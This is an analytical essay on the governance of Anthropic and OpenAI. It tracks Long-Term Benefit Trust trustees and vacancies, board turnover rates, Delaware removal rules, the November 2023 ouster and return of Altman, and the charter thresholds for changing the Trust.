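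OpenAI's public outline of its structure gives no term length for directors of the OpenAI Foundation or OpenAI Group. Unless the bylaws set one, both boards follow Delaware's default, under which a director stays until a successor takes over. A fixed term would change little for OpenAI Group, because the Foundation can replace a Group director at any time.

A fixed term would matter more on the Foundation's board, whose eleven members fill its seats themselves. When terms expire every year, a member leaves unless colleagues decide to keep them, whereas a member with no end date stays until colleagues decide to remove them. Few people enjoy initiating a removal, especially of someone they see at every meeting.

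### What happens when the founders' share lapses

The founders' control of Anthropic's three general seats has no fixed end date. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. The 90-day period presumably prevents a brief dip in membership from ending an arrangement that Anthropic could not easily restore. According to 凤凰网, the founders can also choose to give up their control ten years after the listing, which would be November 2036 at the earliest.

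A rough estimate of how long the share might last assumes that each of the seven founders independently has a 5% chance of leaving the LLC in any year. The first departure then takes about three years on average, and each later one takes longer because fewer founders remain to leave. The average time until only two are left is (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3)/0.05, or about 22 years. At a 10% chance, it is about 11 years. Founders who own billions of dollars of stock and consider the company's mission urgent may well leave less often than that.

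Control could also pass to fewer people before it ends. If the LLC counts a majority of its remaining members, two people can direct the Class F votes once membership has fallen to three, whereas today it takes four. The share lapses only when one more founder leaves.

After the lapse, the Class A shareholders gain a real say over the general seats, and Anthropic's board divides into three groups with three-year terms. The timing makes sense as a defense against takeovers. While the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, a hostile buyer cannot win any general seat, so staggered terms would add no protection. Once that majority is gone, staggered terms slow down anyone who has bought up the Class A shares. The Reuters report links the choice to Anthropic's long-standing worry that powerful AI could fall into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands.

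The change also prolongs the founders' influence. Under section 141(d), when a board first divides into three groups, the first group's terms end at the next annual meeting, the second group's a year later and the third group's a year after that. If the Class F share lapses in June 2045 and Anthropic holds its annual meetings in May, directors whom the founders elected could keep their seats until May 2046, 2047 or 2048, depending on their group. Those in the third group could serve for almost three years after the founders' control ended. If the charter allows it, the board can assign its sitting members to the groups, and so decide who stays longest.

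The Reuters report describes "Anthropic's board" as divided into three "similarly sized" groups, but doesn't specify whether the groups include the Trust's directors. Delaware law permits either arrangement. If all seven directors are included, the groups have two, two and three members. If the Trust's four directors are excluded, each group has one member, and shareholders elect one director a year.

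While the Trust keeps its four seats, the difference matters little to ordinary shareholders, who cannot gain a majority of the board under either version. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would then hold the only large block of seats, while scattered shareholders would elect the other three directors in different years. Including the Trust's seats in the staggered terms could matter a great deal to the Trust itself. Shareholders of a Delaware company with a staggered board can by default remove directors only for cause, so the charter would have to preserve the Trust's right to dismiss its directors at will. Without that right, the trustees might have to keep directors they no longer trusted for up to three years.

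Staggered terms would delay a buyer who wanted control of the whole board only if the Class T share also disappeared and shareholders elected all seven directors.

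## Who has served, for how long, and which seats stood empty

Nine people have served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since September 2023, and five have left. Only Neil Buddy Shah has served the whole time. The Trust had five trustees for its first three months and has not had five since.

### The nine trustees

The table counts months from the month of joining to the month of leaving, or to December 2026 for trustees still in office.

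| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left | Months | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Sept 2023 | In office | 39 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development nonprofit | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 28 | Term concluded |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 28 | Term concluded |
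| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Sept 2023 | Apr 2024 | 7 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | 3 | Possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | In office | 18 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | 7 | Executive job at Anthropic |
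| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution | July 2026 | In office | 5 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Oct 2026 | In office | 2 | |

Some accounts put Bernanke's appointment in June 2026. Anthropic announced it on July 9, and Reuters carried the news the same day.

Three of the five departures involved other work. Matheny left because of an existing job, Christiano to enter government, and Cuéllar to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment to the Trust in January, Cuéllar planned to leave Carnegie in July and run a research center and a scholarship program at Stanford. The Trust recruits people with prominent careers whom other employers also want.

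The other two departures are harder to explain. If the founding trustees' one-year terms ran from the announcement in September 2023, Bahl and Robinson were four months into their third terms when Anthropic said their terms had concluded. The terms may follow a different calendar, or the two may have left early.

On the same assumption about dates, the trustees have made eight renewals: three for Shah, two each for Bahl and Robinson, and one for Fontaine. No trustee is known to have been refused renewal, although Bahl and Robinson may have been if their terms did end in January. Eight renewals out of eight would suggest a renewal rate close to 100%, but counting those two as refusals would lower it to 80%. In the simple model of renewal, these rates imply very different lengths of service, but trustees have left for other reasons before the difference could matter.

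### Three trustees for most of the time

Five seats over 39 months make 195 seat-months. Trustees filled 137 of them, which leaves 58 empty, or 30%.

| Period | Trustees in office | Months | Empty seat-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Dec 2023 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Dec 2023–Apr 2024 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Apr 2024–June 2025 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| June 2025–Jan 2026 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Jan–July 2026 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| July–Aug 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
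| Aug–Oct 2026 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Nearly half of the shortfall comes from the fourteen months after Christiano left. Anthropic said at the time that the trustees would elect replacements for Christiano and Matheny "in due course." Fontaine arrived eighteen months after Matheny left, and the second seat was still empty when Bahl and Robinson left. In July 2026, Anthropic said that one more trustee would follow Bernanke, according to 杨's *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a Chinese news report. Cuéllar left the next month, so Stubbs's arrival in October brought the Trust back only to four.

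Trustees have good reason to search slowly, because they will probably renew whomever they pick and a bad trustee could do more harm than an empty seat. But the vacancies left fewer people to make the Trust's decisions, including the choice of new trustees. The lowest confirmed membership was three. It may have fallen briefly to two in January 2026, because Anthropic announced the departures of Bahl and Robinson together with Cuéllar's appointment. Either Shah and Fontaine chose Cuéllar by themselves, or Bahl and Robinson stayed for the vote and four trustees chose him.

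Going by the announcement dates, three trustees were in office for each of the other three appointments to the Trust and for all four of its appointments to Anthropic's board. The trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson when Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings became directors, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar when Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan joined the board. With three trustees in office, Shah and one colleague could have decided any appointment that needed only a simple majority. Some of these decisions may have been made before the announcements, when the Trust had more members, since a search can take months.

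### From AI safety to economics and physics

In 2023, Anthropic said the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Matheny and Christiano, the two with the most AI experience, were the first to leave. Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had spent years researching alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. No alignment researcher has joined since, so the Trust has been without one for 32 months.

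The new trustees had other kinds of expertise. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council, the State Department and in Congress, and Anthropic presented the appointment as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, came closest to replacing the lost expertise because he had helped lead the state's working group on frontier AI models, but he stayed for only seven months. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defense and technology, and has written about whether AI-assisted research can be reproduced, according to Kahn.

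Anthropic's descriptions of the trustees' fields also changed, though not consistently. The announcement of Bernanke's appointment left out AI safety. Four months later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) again listed the four fields from 2023. By then Stubbs was the only newcomer, so the later list is better read as describing what the Trust should contain than who its members were.

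A trustee's career is only a rough guide to what the trustee worries about. Bernanke, for example, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. Trustees also spend much of their effort choosing directors, and an experienced judge of institutions may do that better than a machine-learning researcher. The case for such trustees would be stronger if they had appointed safety specialists to the board, but the four directors they chose are known for their work in data software, streaming video, corporate finance and medicine.

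### The directors the Trust elects

| Director | Known for | Joined | Left | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder and chairman of Netflix | May 2025 | In office | 19 |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Feb 2026 | In office | 10 |
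| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | Apr 2026 | In office | 8 |

The first date comes from Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* (2024), an index entry for Anthropic's announcement. The third comes from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Anthropic did not say at the time that the Trust had chosen Liddell, but loops inferred it by elimination, because shareholders had elected the other three directors.

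The Trust was slow to use its growing right to elect directors. In May 2024 it could fill one of the five seats, and it was scheduled to gain a second in July and a third in November. The November date suggests that the board had declared the fundraising milestone met by about March, so the directors who stood to lose their majority seem not to have delayed that declaration.

The Trust's later appointments were delayed. Luke Muehlhauser, a director who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, stepped down as Kreps joined, and the Trust was due to take over his seat in July 2024. Hastings joined ten months later. Daniela Amodei apparently already held the third seat, and the trustees left her in it, which required no vote. Liddell became the Trust's third appointee in February 2026, fifteen months after its right to choose a third director took effect.

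If the schedule held, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board seventeen months after the Trust gained the right to choose one. They held one of the four filled seats until May 2025, then two of five, and three of six from February 2026. The charter apparently set no deadline for using the right, and trustees who were content with Amodei had no reason to hurry. Outsiders who knew only the schedule would have thought the appointees controlled the board well over a year before they did.

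According to Anthropic, Narasimhan's appointment finally gave the trustees' appointees four of the seven board seats. They held that majority for about five weeks, until Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026. His reasons remain unclear, though loops guessed that he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still vacant on October 7, when loops wrote that the trustees should fill it. It is unclear whether they have since done so.

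While the seat was empty, Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote could let the shareholder-elected directors outvote the Trust's three. Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing at the time. It filed a confidential draft in June and amended its charter in September. There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and the trustees could have ended the imbalance at any time by filling the seat.

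The November amendment to the prospectus promises that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. The authorized number includes vacant seats, so a vacancy like the one Kreps left would not break the promise.

The directors elected by shareholders changed far less. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, were on the board in May 2024 and were still there in October 2026. Hastings, now the longest-serving of the Trust's appointees, joined in May 2025. The shareholder-elected directors would therefore usually have more first-hand knowledge in a dispute over what the board had decided earlier, or why.

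### OpenAI's directors since November 2023

OpenAI replaced most of its board in November 2023. The table lists everyone who has served since then on the nonprofit's board, which became the OpenAI Foundation's board in October 2025. Months of service run from November 2023, or from the date a member joined if that was later, on the assumption that no other changes have taken place in 2026.

| Director | Background | Joined | Left | Months |
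|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | 2018 | In office | 37 |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Nov 2023 | In office | 37 |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Nov 2023 | Nov 2025 | 24 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Mar 2024 (returned) | In office | 33 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Mar 2024 | In office | 33 |
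| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive and lawyer | Mar 2024 | In office | 33 |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of Instacart | Mar 2024 | Mid-2025 | About 17 |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | In office | 30 |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon | Aug 2024 | In office | 28 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Jan 2025 | In office | 23 |
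| David Vélez | Founder of Nubank | By July 2026 | In office | About 5 |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | By July 2026 | In office | About 5 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Sept 2026 | In office | 3 |

Only two people have left. Simo moved into management as OpenAI's chief executive of applications. Summers resigned after his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were published.

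The board has grown from three members to eleven. It has no equivalent of the Trust's empty seats, because it adds members whenever it finds someone suitable and has no obvious full size. It overlaps heavily with the board of OpenAI Group, so the two boards have had nearly the same turnover since the restructuring.

### How fast the three groups turn over

Dividing departures by total years of service gives a rate that can be compared across groups of different sizes. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced so few departures. The interval assumes that people leave independently of one another and at a constant rate.

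| Group | Years of service | Departures | Departures per year of service | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | 11.4 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.14 to 1.02 |
| Directors elected by the Trust | 5.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 1.10 |
| OpenAI's directors | 25.7 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.28 |

At the observed rate of departures, a trustee stays about 2.3 years on average. The plausible range is one to seven years, so the membership could be changing quickly or fairly stable. For the directors elected by the Trust, a single departure provides almost no evidence of how long they typically stay.

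The trustees' departure rate is more than five times that of OpenAI's directors. If both groups had the same underlying rate, the trustees would account for five or more of the seven departures only about 3% of the time. But Bahl and Robinson left together, perhaps for a shared reason, and counting their exit as one event raises that probability to about 8%.

The choice of starting date matters even more. Five of OpenAI's six directors lost their seats in November 2023, including Altman, who later returned. Starting the count one month earlier raises the number of departures from two to seven and OpenAI's rate from 0.08 to about 0.27. Both starting dates are valid, but neither produces a typical turnover rate, because the board changed almost entirely in one crisis and hardly at all afterward.

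Eight of OpenAI's eleven directors have served since January 2025 or earlier, compared with only one of the four trustees in office, Shah.

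## How members are removed, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board lost five of its six members in November 2023. Fellow directors removed Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Within a week, three more directors gave up their seats as part of the deal that brought Altman back as chief executive, although nobody outside the board had the legal power to remove them.

### Removal at will, removal for cause and non-renewal

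Suppose a director votes against the chief executive's plans at every meeting. If shareholders can remove directors at will, they can dismiss this one at any time without giving a reason. If they need cause, disagreement is not enough, so the director serves out the term. Non-renewal also requires no accusation, but the director's opponents have to wait for the term to end.

Under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, shareholders can by default remove a director by a majority of the voting shares. In most cases they do not have to prove cause, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. A founder who holds most of the votes can therefore remove a director between annual elections.

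Delaware's courts have upheld this right. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017) describes a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required more than a simple majority of shareholders to remove a director. The judge struck it down because the statute lets a simple majority do so. An earlier ruling, on VAALCO Energy, had rejected bylaws that allowed removal only for cause.

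Directors of a company with shares cannot remove one another. Mondaq, a legal news service, describes a 2010 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down even a proposed bylaw that would have forced a director out indirectly, by cutting the number of seats below the number of directors.

Shareholders can remove directors without cause by default, but they usually need cause if the board is staggered. Otherwise a hostile buyer with most of the votes could dismiss the whole board at once instead of waiting for terms to end, and staggered terms would offer no protection. According to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), a company can leave thirteen months between annual meetings, and most hostile bidders will not keep an offer open that long.

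At Anthropic, only the Trust can remove its own directors without cause, but the statute does not give it the same exclusive power over removal for cause. As the statute is worded, holders of a majority of all the shares that vote for directors could remove one of the Trust's directors for misconduct. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they might be able to do this alone, unless Anthropic's charter rules it out.

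### Who can remove whom

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Person | Who can remove them | Need for cause | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | None at renewal | Final prospectus; the trust agreement governs removal mid-term |
| Three of the Trust's directors | The Trust | None | Prospectus |
| The Trust's fourth director | The Trust, but the board's nominating committee can refuse and call an employee vote | None, but the committee can refuse only if the Trust alleges no misconduct | Prospectus |
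| Anthropic's other three directors | A majority of the general vote, which four founders can supply | None by default | Delaware law, unless the charter differs |
| OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits | None for the Foundation | OpenAI Group's charter |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | Their fellow directors | None under the 2016 bylaws | Current bylaws absent from OpenAI's public outline |
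| OpenAI's chief executive | Two-thirds of Group's non-employee directors | None reported | Bylaws that OpenAI did not announce, known from a court case |

Anthropic's trustees have little need for a power to remove a colleague mid-term, because they never have to wait more than a year for the term to end. General trust law also lets a court remove a trustee for a serious breach of duty. The company and the long-standing shareholders who can enforce the trust agreement are the most likely to request this. Large majorities of stockholders can instead change the Trust itself.

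The founders have power over the three general seats, including Dario Amodei's. Four of the seven founders could remove him from his seat between annual meetings, but he would remain chief executive until the board dismissed him.

The Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors, and Not For Private Gain found in Group's charter that two-thirds of shareholders can too. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that only the Foundation could remove directors. But under the conditions that Delaware's attorney general secured, as Delaware News (2025) lists them, only the Foundation's power to appoint directors is exclusive, and California's conditions are the same on this point.

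This second route is limited. If the threshold counts all shares, then at the October 2025 holdings, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would require Microsoft's votes and about 84% of the votes held by the remaining shareholders. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove at most three directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose their successors. Not For Private Gain still objects that investors could use the power against directors they consider too devoted to the mission.

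The Foundation's powers also protect the people who run OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit after Elon Musk's group bid $97.4 billion for its assets. These rights would help the nonprofit resist a hostile takeover and overrule other investors. *Not For Private Gain* argues that if most of the Foundation's directors put the company first, their power to hire and fire mainly strengthens them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

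### How OpenAI's directors could remove one another

The Foundation has no shareholders, so Delaware law gives the shareholders' role to its members. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry, contains the nonprofit's January 2016 bylaws, which made the directors themselves the members. A majority could elect new directors, set the number of seats, and remove any director with or without cause. They could do all this by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or warning the others.

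Dismissing the chief executive required a board decision. The directors could make it at a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or in writing, if all of them signed. Altman and Brockman were both directors, so notice of a meeting would have alerted them, and a written decision would have needed their signatures. But any four of the six directors could remove the other two from the board without notice. Once the other four had removed Altman and Brockman, they would be the whole board and could dismiss Altman in writing.

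These bylaws capped the board at seven directors and the Foundation has eleven, so OpenAI has since changed at least part of them. It is unclear which clauses applied in November 2023, or whether the four directors used this procedure. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting to fire Altman, and that colleagues removed him from the board shortly afterward. If the 2016 clauses still applied and Brockman was still a director, he was entitled to notice of that meeting.

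### Five days in November

The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority of the six-member board was four, so without a vote from Altman or Brockman, the dismissal needed the support of all four, and they all voted for it.

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Fan and Nguyen write that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew in advance. The board named her interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day.

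By Saturday, under pressure from investors and employees, the board reportedly wanted both men back. Murati tried to rehire them, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two and resigned. The signers said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. They also asked for two new independent directors and named Bret Taylor as one of their choices. Murati and Sutskever both signed, Sutskever three days after voting for the dismissal. By later counts, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed.

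Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, which Altman rejoined the following March.

Microsoft and the employees had no vote on the board. Under the 2016 bylaws, only the sitting directors could have elected Taylor and Summers, so the directors who yielded used their own legal power to hand over control.

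### What the review and the trial added

The board's explanation stayed vague that week. According to Fortune (2023), the company told employees in a statement that the dismissal did not stem from malfeasance or from OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. It blamed "a breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. Outsiders guessed that the directors thought Altman was selling AI products too quickly, without proper safeguards.

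The law firm WilmerHale later conducted an independent review and found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the decision, as Stokel-Walker recounts. It concluded in March 2024 that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer, and had not expected to destabilize the company. The board that commissioned the review had been formed because of Altman's return, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

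More evidence came from *Musk v. Altman*, which a jury in Oakland, California, heard in the spring of 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

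Murati's recorded testimony supported the complaint about candor. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her objecting to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Yet she was also among those who did most to bring Altman back. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realize that she was deciding the outcome.

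Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the job offers. California Insider reports that he wanted to keep OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment. Musk's side alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer a "coup" and seize the board. In both accounts, Microsoft had a great deal of money at stake and could protect it without a board vote.

### The two-thirds rule of October 2025

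Altman is now harder to fire. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of Group's non-employee directors to fire the chief executive, where previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Neither Taylor's announcement of the new structure nor OpenAI's public outline mentions the change. It became public in May 2026 through an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk.

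Under the Nutrisystem ruling, a company can't use a bylaw like this to protect directors from its shareholders. A bylaw that protects an executive from the directors is a different case, because under the Delaware Code officers serve on whatever terms the bylaws or the board set, and bylaws can require more than a majority for a board decision.

If nobody has joined or left since September 2026, Group has nine directors, and all except Altman are non-employees. A dismissal needs the votes of two-thirds of those eight non-employees, which rounds up to six. The table compares this with a simple majority of the same directors.

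| Non-employee directors | Votes for a simple majority | Votes for two-thirds | Refusals that save the chief executive under the two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (November 2023) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 (May 2026) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 (December 2026) | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

When the rule came to light, Group had six non-employee directors, so a two-thirds vote required four of them, the same as a simple majority. Since David Vélez and Robin Vince joined, the rule has required one more vote than a simple majority. It would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors at the time, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, voted to dismiss him. The vote would also have met a two-thirds threshold for the full board, since four of the six directors supported dismissal.

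Shopifreaks gives Schizer's count slightly differently, saying that in May Altman needed the support of only two other directors to keep his job. That figure fits a rule that counts all seven voting directors, because dismissal would take five votes and Altman and two others could block it. If the rule counts only non-employee directors, he needed three supporters. With nine directors, both versions require six votes for dismissal, so Altman could keep his job with the support of three others.

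Shopifreaks also cites a 2024 finding by the proxy adviser ISS that just over a third of large American companies still had supermajority rules, which most governance organizations regard as a tool of entrenchment. Such figures usually concern shareholder votes, so they are weak evidence of how unusual it is to protect a chief executive from the board. A better defense of OpenAI's rule is that directors who want to remove the chief executive are more likely to have prepared their case if they can get six of the eight directors to agree.

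### Whether the Foundation could get round it

The Foundation does not vote on whether to dismiss the chief executive, but it can change which directors do. Suppose five of Group's eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman and three refuse, which leaves the five one vote short of the required two-thirds. All eight also sit on the Foundation's board, along with Altman, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. If Kolter and Christiano side with the five, they have seven of the Foundation's eleven votes and can remove one of the three opponents from Group's board. The five would then make up more than two-thirds of the seven remaining non-employee directors and could dismiss Altman without appointing anyone new.

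Four Group directors would be enough if both Kolter and Christiano joined them. Together they would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes and could remove two opponents from Group's board. Six non-employee directors would remain on that board, and the four would make up exactly two-thirds of them. If only three Group directors were in favor, the plan would fail, because with Kolter and Christiano they would have five votes at the Foundation, one short of a majority.

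The Foundation can thus reduce the number of Group directors needed for a dismissal from six to four. This assumes that the Foundation decides by simple majority and that the two-thirds rule counts only directors in office. The Foundation's powers could change if OpenAI sells shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation would keep them.

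Using this route would be unpleasant because the directors would have to keep serving on the Foundation's board with colleagues they had dismissed from the Group's. Losing a Group seat does not end anyone's service at the Foundation. Altman also sits on the Foundation's board and would normally learn of the meeting beforehand. A majority could prevent this by first removing him from the Foundation without notice, if the 2016 clause still applies. But the directors of 2023 also acted by surprise, and as a result they lost support they needed within days.

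### Why the dismissal did not last

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, treats the case as a defeat of formal power, in which Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce reinstated Altman after the nonprofit's board fired him. It connects this with "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for how market pressures slowly destroy a company's social mission. On this reading, a board can dismiss a chief executive only if the staff and investors will tolerate it.

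Others blame this particular board. Witnesses at the trial accused it of following bad legal advice, but governance experts said in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) that poor governance was the more likely cause. WilmerHale's findings also support this explanation. The board's decision might have stood if it had documented its case, found a committed successor and given Microsoft some warning.

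Murati's role is the best evidence for blaming the board. She shared the board's central complaint, but it made her interim chief executive without making sure she would support the dismissal. People familiar with the directors' thinking later said the directors had expected more support inside the company because of complaints from senior managers. Employees heard no examples of the dishonesty the board alleged. If Murati had told employees in November 2023 what she told the jury in 2026, some of them would probably have hesitated to sign the letter.

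Even with better preparation, the board would have faced Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. Employees who signed the letter could expect to remain employed, so they risked little by threatening to leave. Letting them go would not have served the mission, because they would have carried on much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Preparation might have reduced the number willing to leave, but the board would still have depended on enough of them staying. It is unclear from one case how many would have stayed, and OpenAI's directors have not tried to remove the chief executive again.

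Because Anthropic has shareholders, its directors cannot remove one another, which would put them in a more awkward position than OpenAI's if they dismissed their chief executive. Unless the bylaws demand more, four of the seven directors can dismiss Dario Amodei from that job, so the Trust's four could do it if they all agreed. But Amodei would keep his board seat as long as four founders supported him, and he could attend the meetings at which the other directors chose his successor.

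## Who can change or override the rules

A term limit restrains a board only if the board cannot easily repeal it. Suppose a five-member board elects its own successors, its bylaws allow each member five one-year terms, and three votes can amend the bylaws. Three allies nearing the end of their fifth year can repeal the limit and stay. OpenAI's nonprofit has already changed its limit on the size of its board. Outsiders can also change the rules to remove members, as the parent company of Ben & Jerry's did when it imposed a term limit on the brand's independent directors.

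A high threshold for amending a rule helps only if it also applies to amending the threshold itself. Otherwise a bare majority could repeal the threshold first and the rule afterward. Under Delaware law, a clause in a company charter that requires a larger majority can be changed only by that same majority. Anthropic's trustees, however, serve under a trust agreement as well as a charter, and protecting one document is of little use if someone can get the same result through the other.

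### The failsafe provisions before Anthropic's listing

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under what it called "failsafe" provisions. Morley and colleagues explained that these provisions protect stockholders against the trustees' actions. Without them, the company would be stuck with trustees who turned out to be reckless or incompetent.

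The stockholder majorities required to change the rules rose as the Trust gained power, which fits Anthropic's wish to leave room to correct early mistakes. Later, the stockholders who most want a change may be those who object to something the trustees have just done.

Anthropic did not say how large the required majorities were. In mid-2024 the blog AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights under the charter in either of two ways, both of which also required board approval.

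| Who had to approve | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1: the founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Route 1: Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | More than 50% | 50% |
| Route 1: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Route 2: all voting stock counted together | 75% | 85% |
| Either route: the board | 75% of directors | 75% of directors |

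Until November 2025, Route 1 could succeed without a majority of all votes. For example, the founders might hold 30% of the votes, Series A investors 10%, other preferred investors 40%, and employees with common shares the remaining 20%. Slightly more than half of each of the first three groups would have been enough, or about 40% of all votes. The later thresholds raised this to 57.5%. The blog called Anthropic's talk of supermajorities "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules, and the complaint is fair in this example.

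The founders had a strong position on both routes. If seven founders held equal blocks, route 1 at first required the support of four and later six, at which point any two could block it. On route 2, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block a change after November 2025. The founders owned about a tenth of the company by October 2026, or about 14% excluding Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes. Some other investors also held non-voting stock, so the founders may have had more than 15% of the votes, enough to block route 2 as well.

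The board requirement became the better protection for the Trust. Reaching 75% takes six of the seven directors, so at least three of the Trust's four appointees must agree. Until May 2025 the requirement offered almost no protection, because the Trust had appointed only one of the board's four members. The other three made up exactly 75% if the rule counted directors in office.

The charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 seemed to protect the Trust even more. loops found no clause in it letting other shareholders override the trustees. A supermajority of several classes could turn the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares, but only with the Trust's consent. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement.

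### What critics could not see

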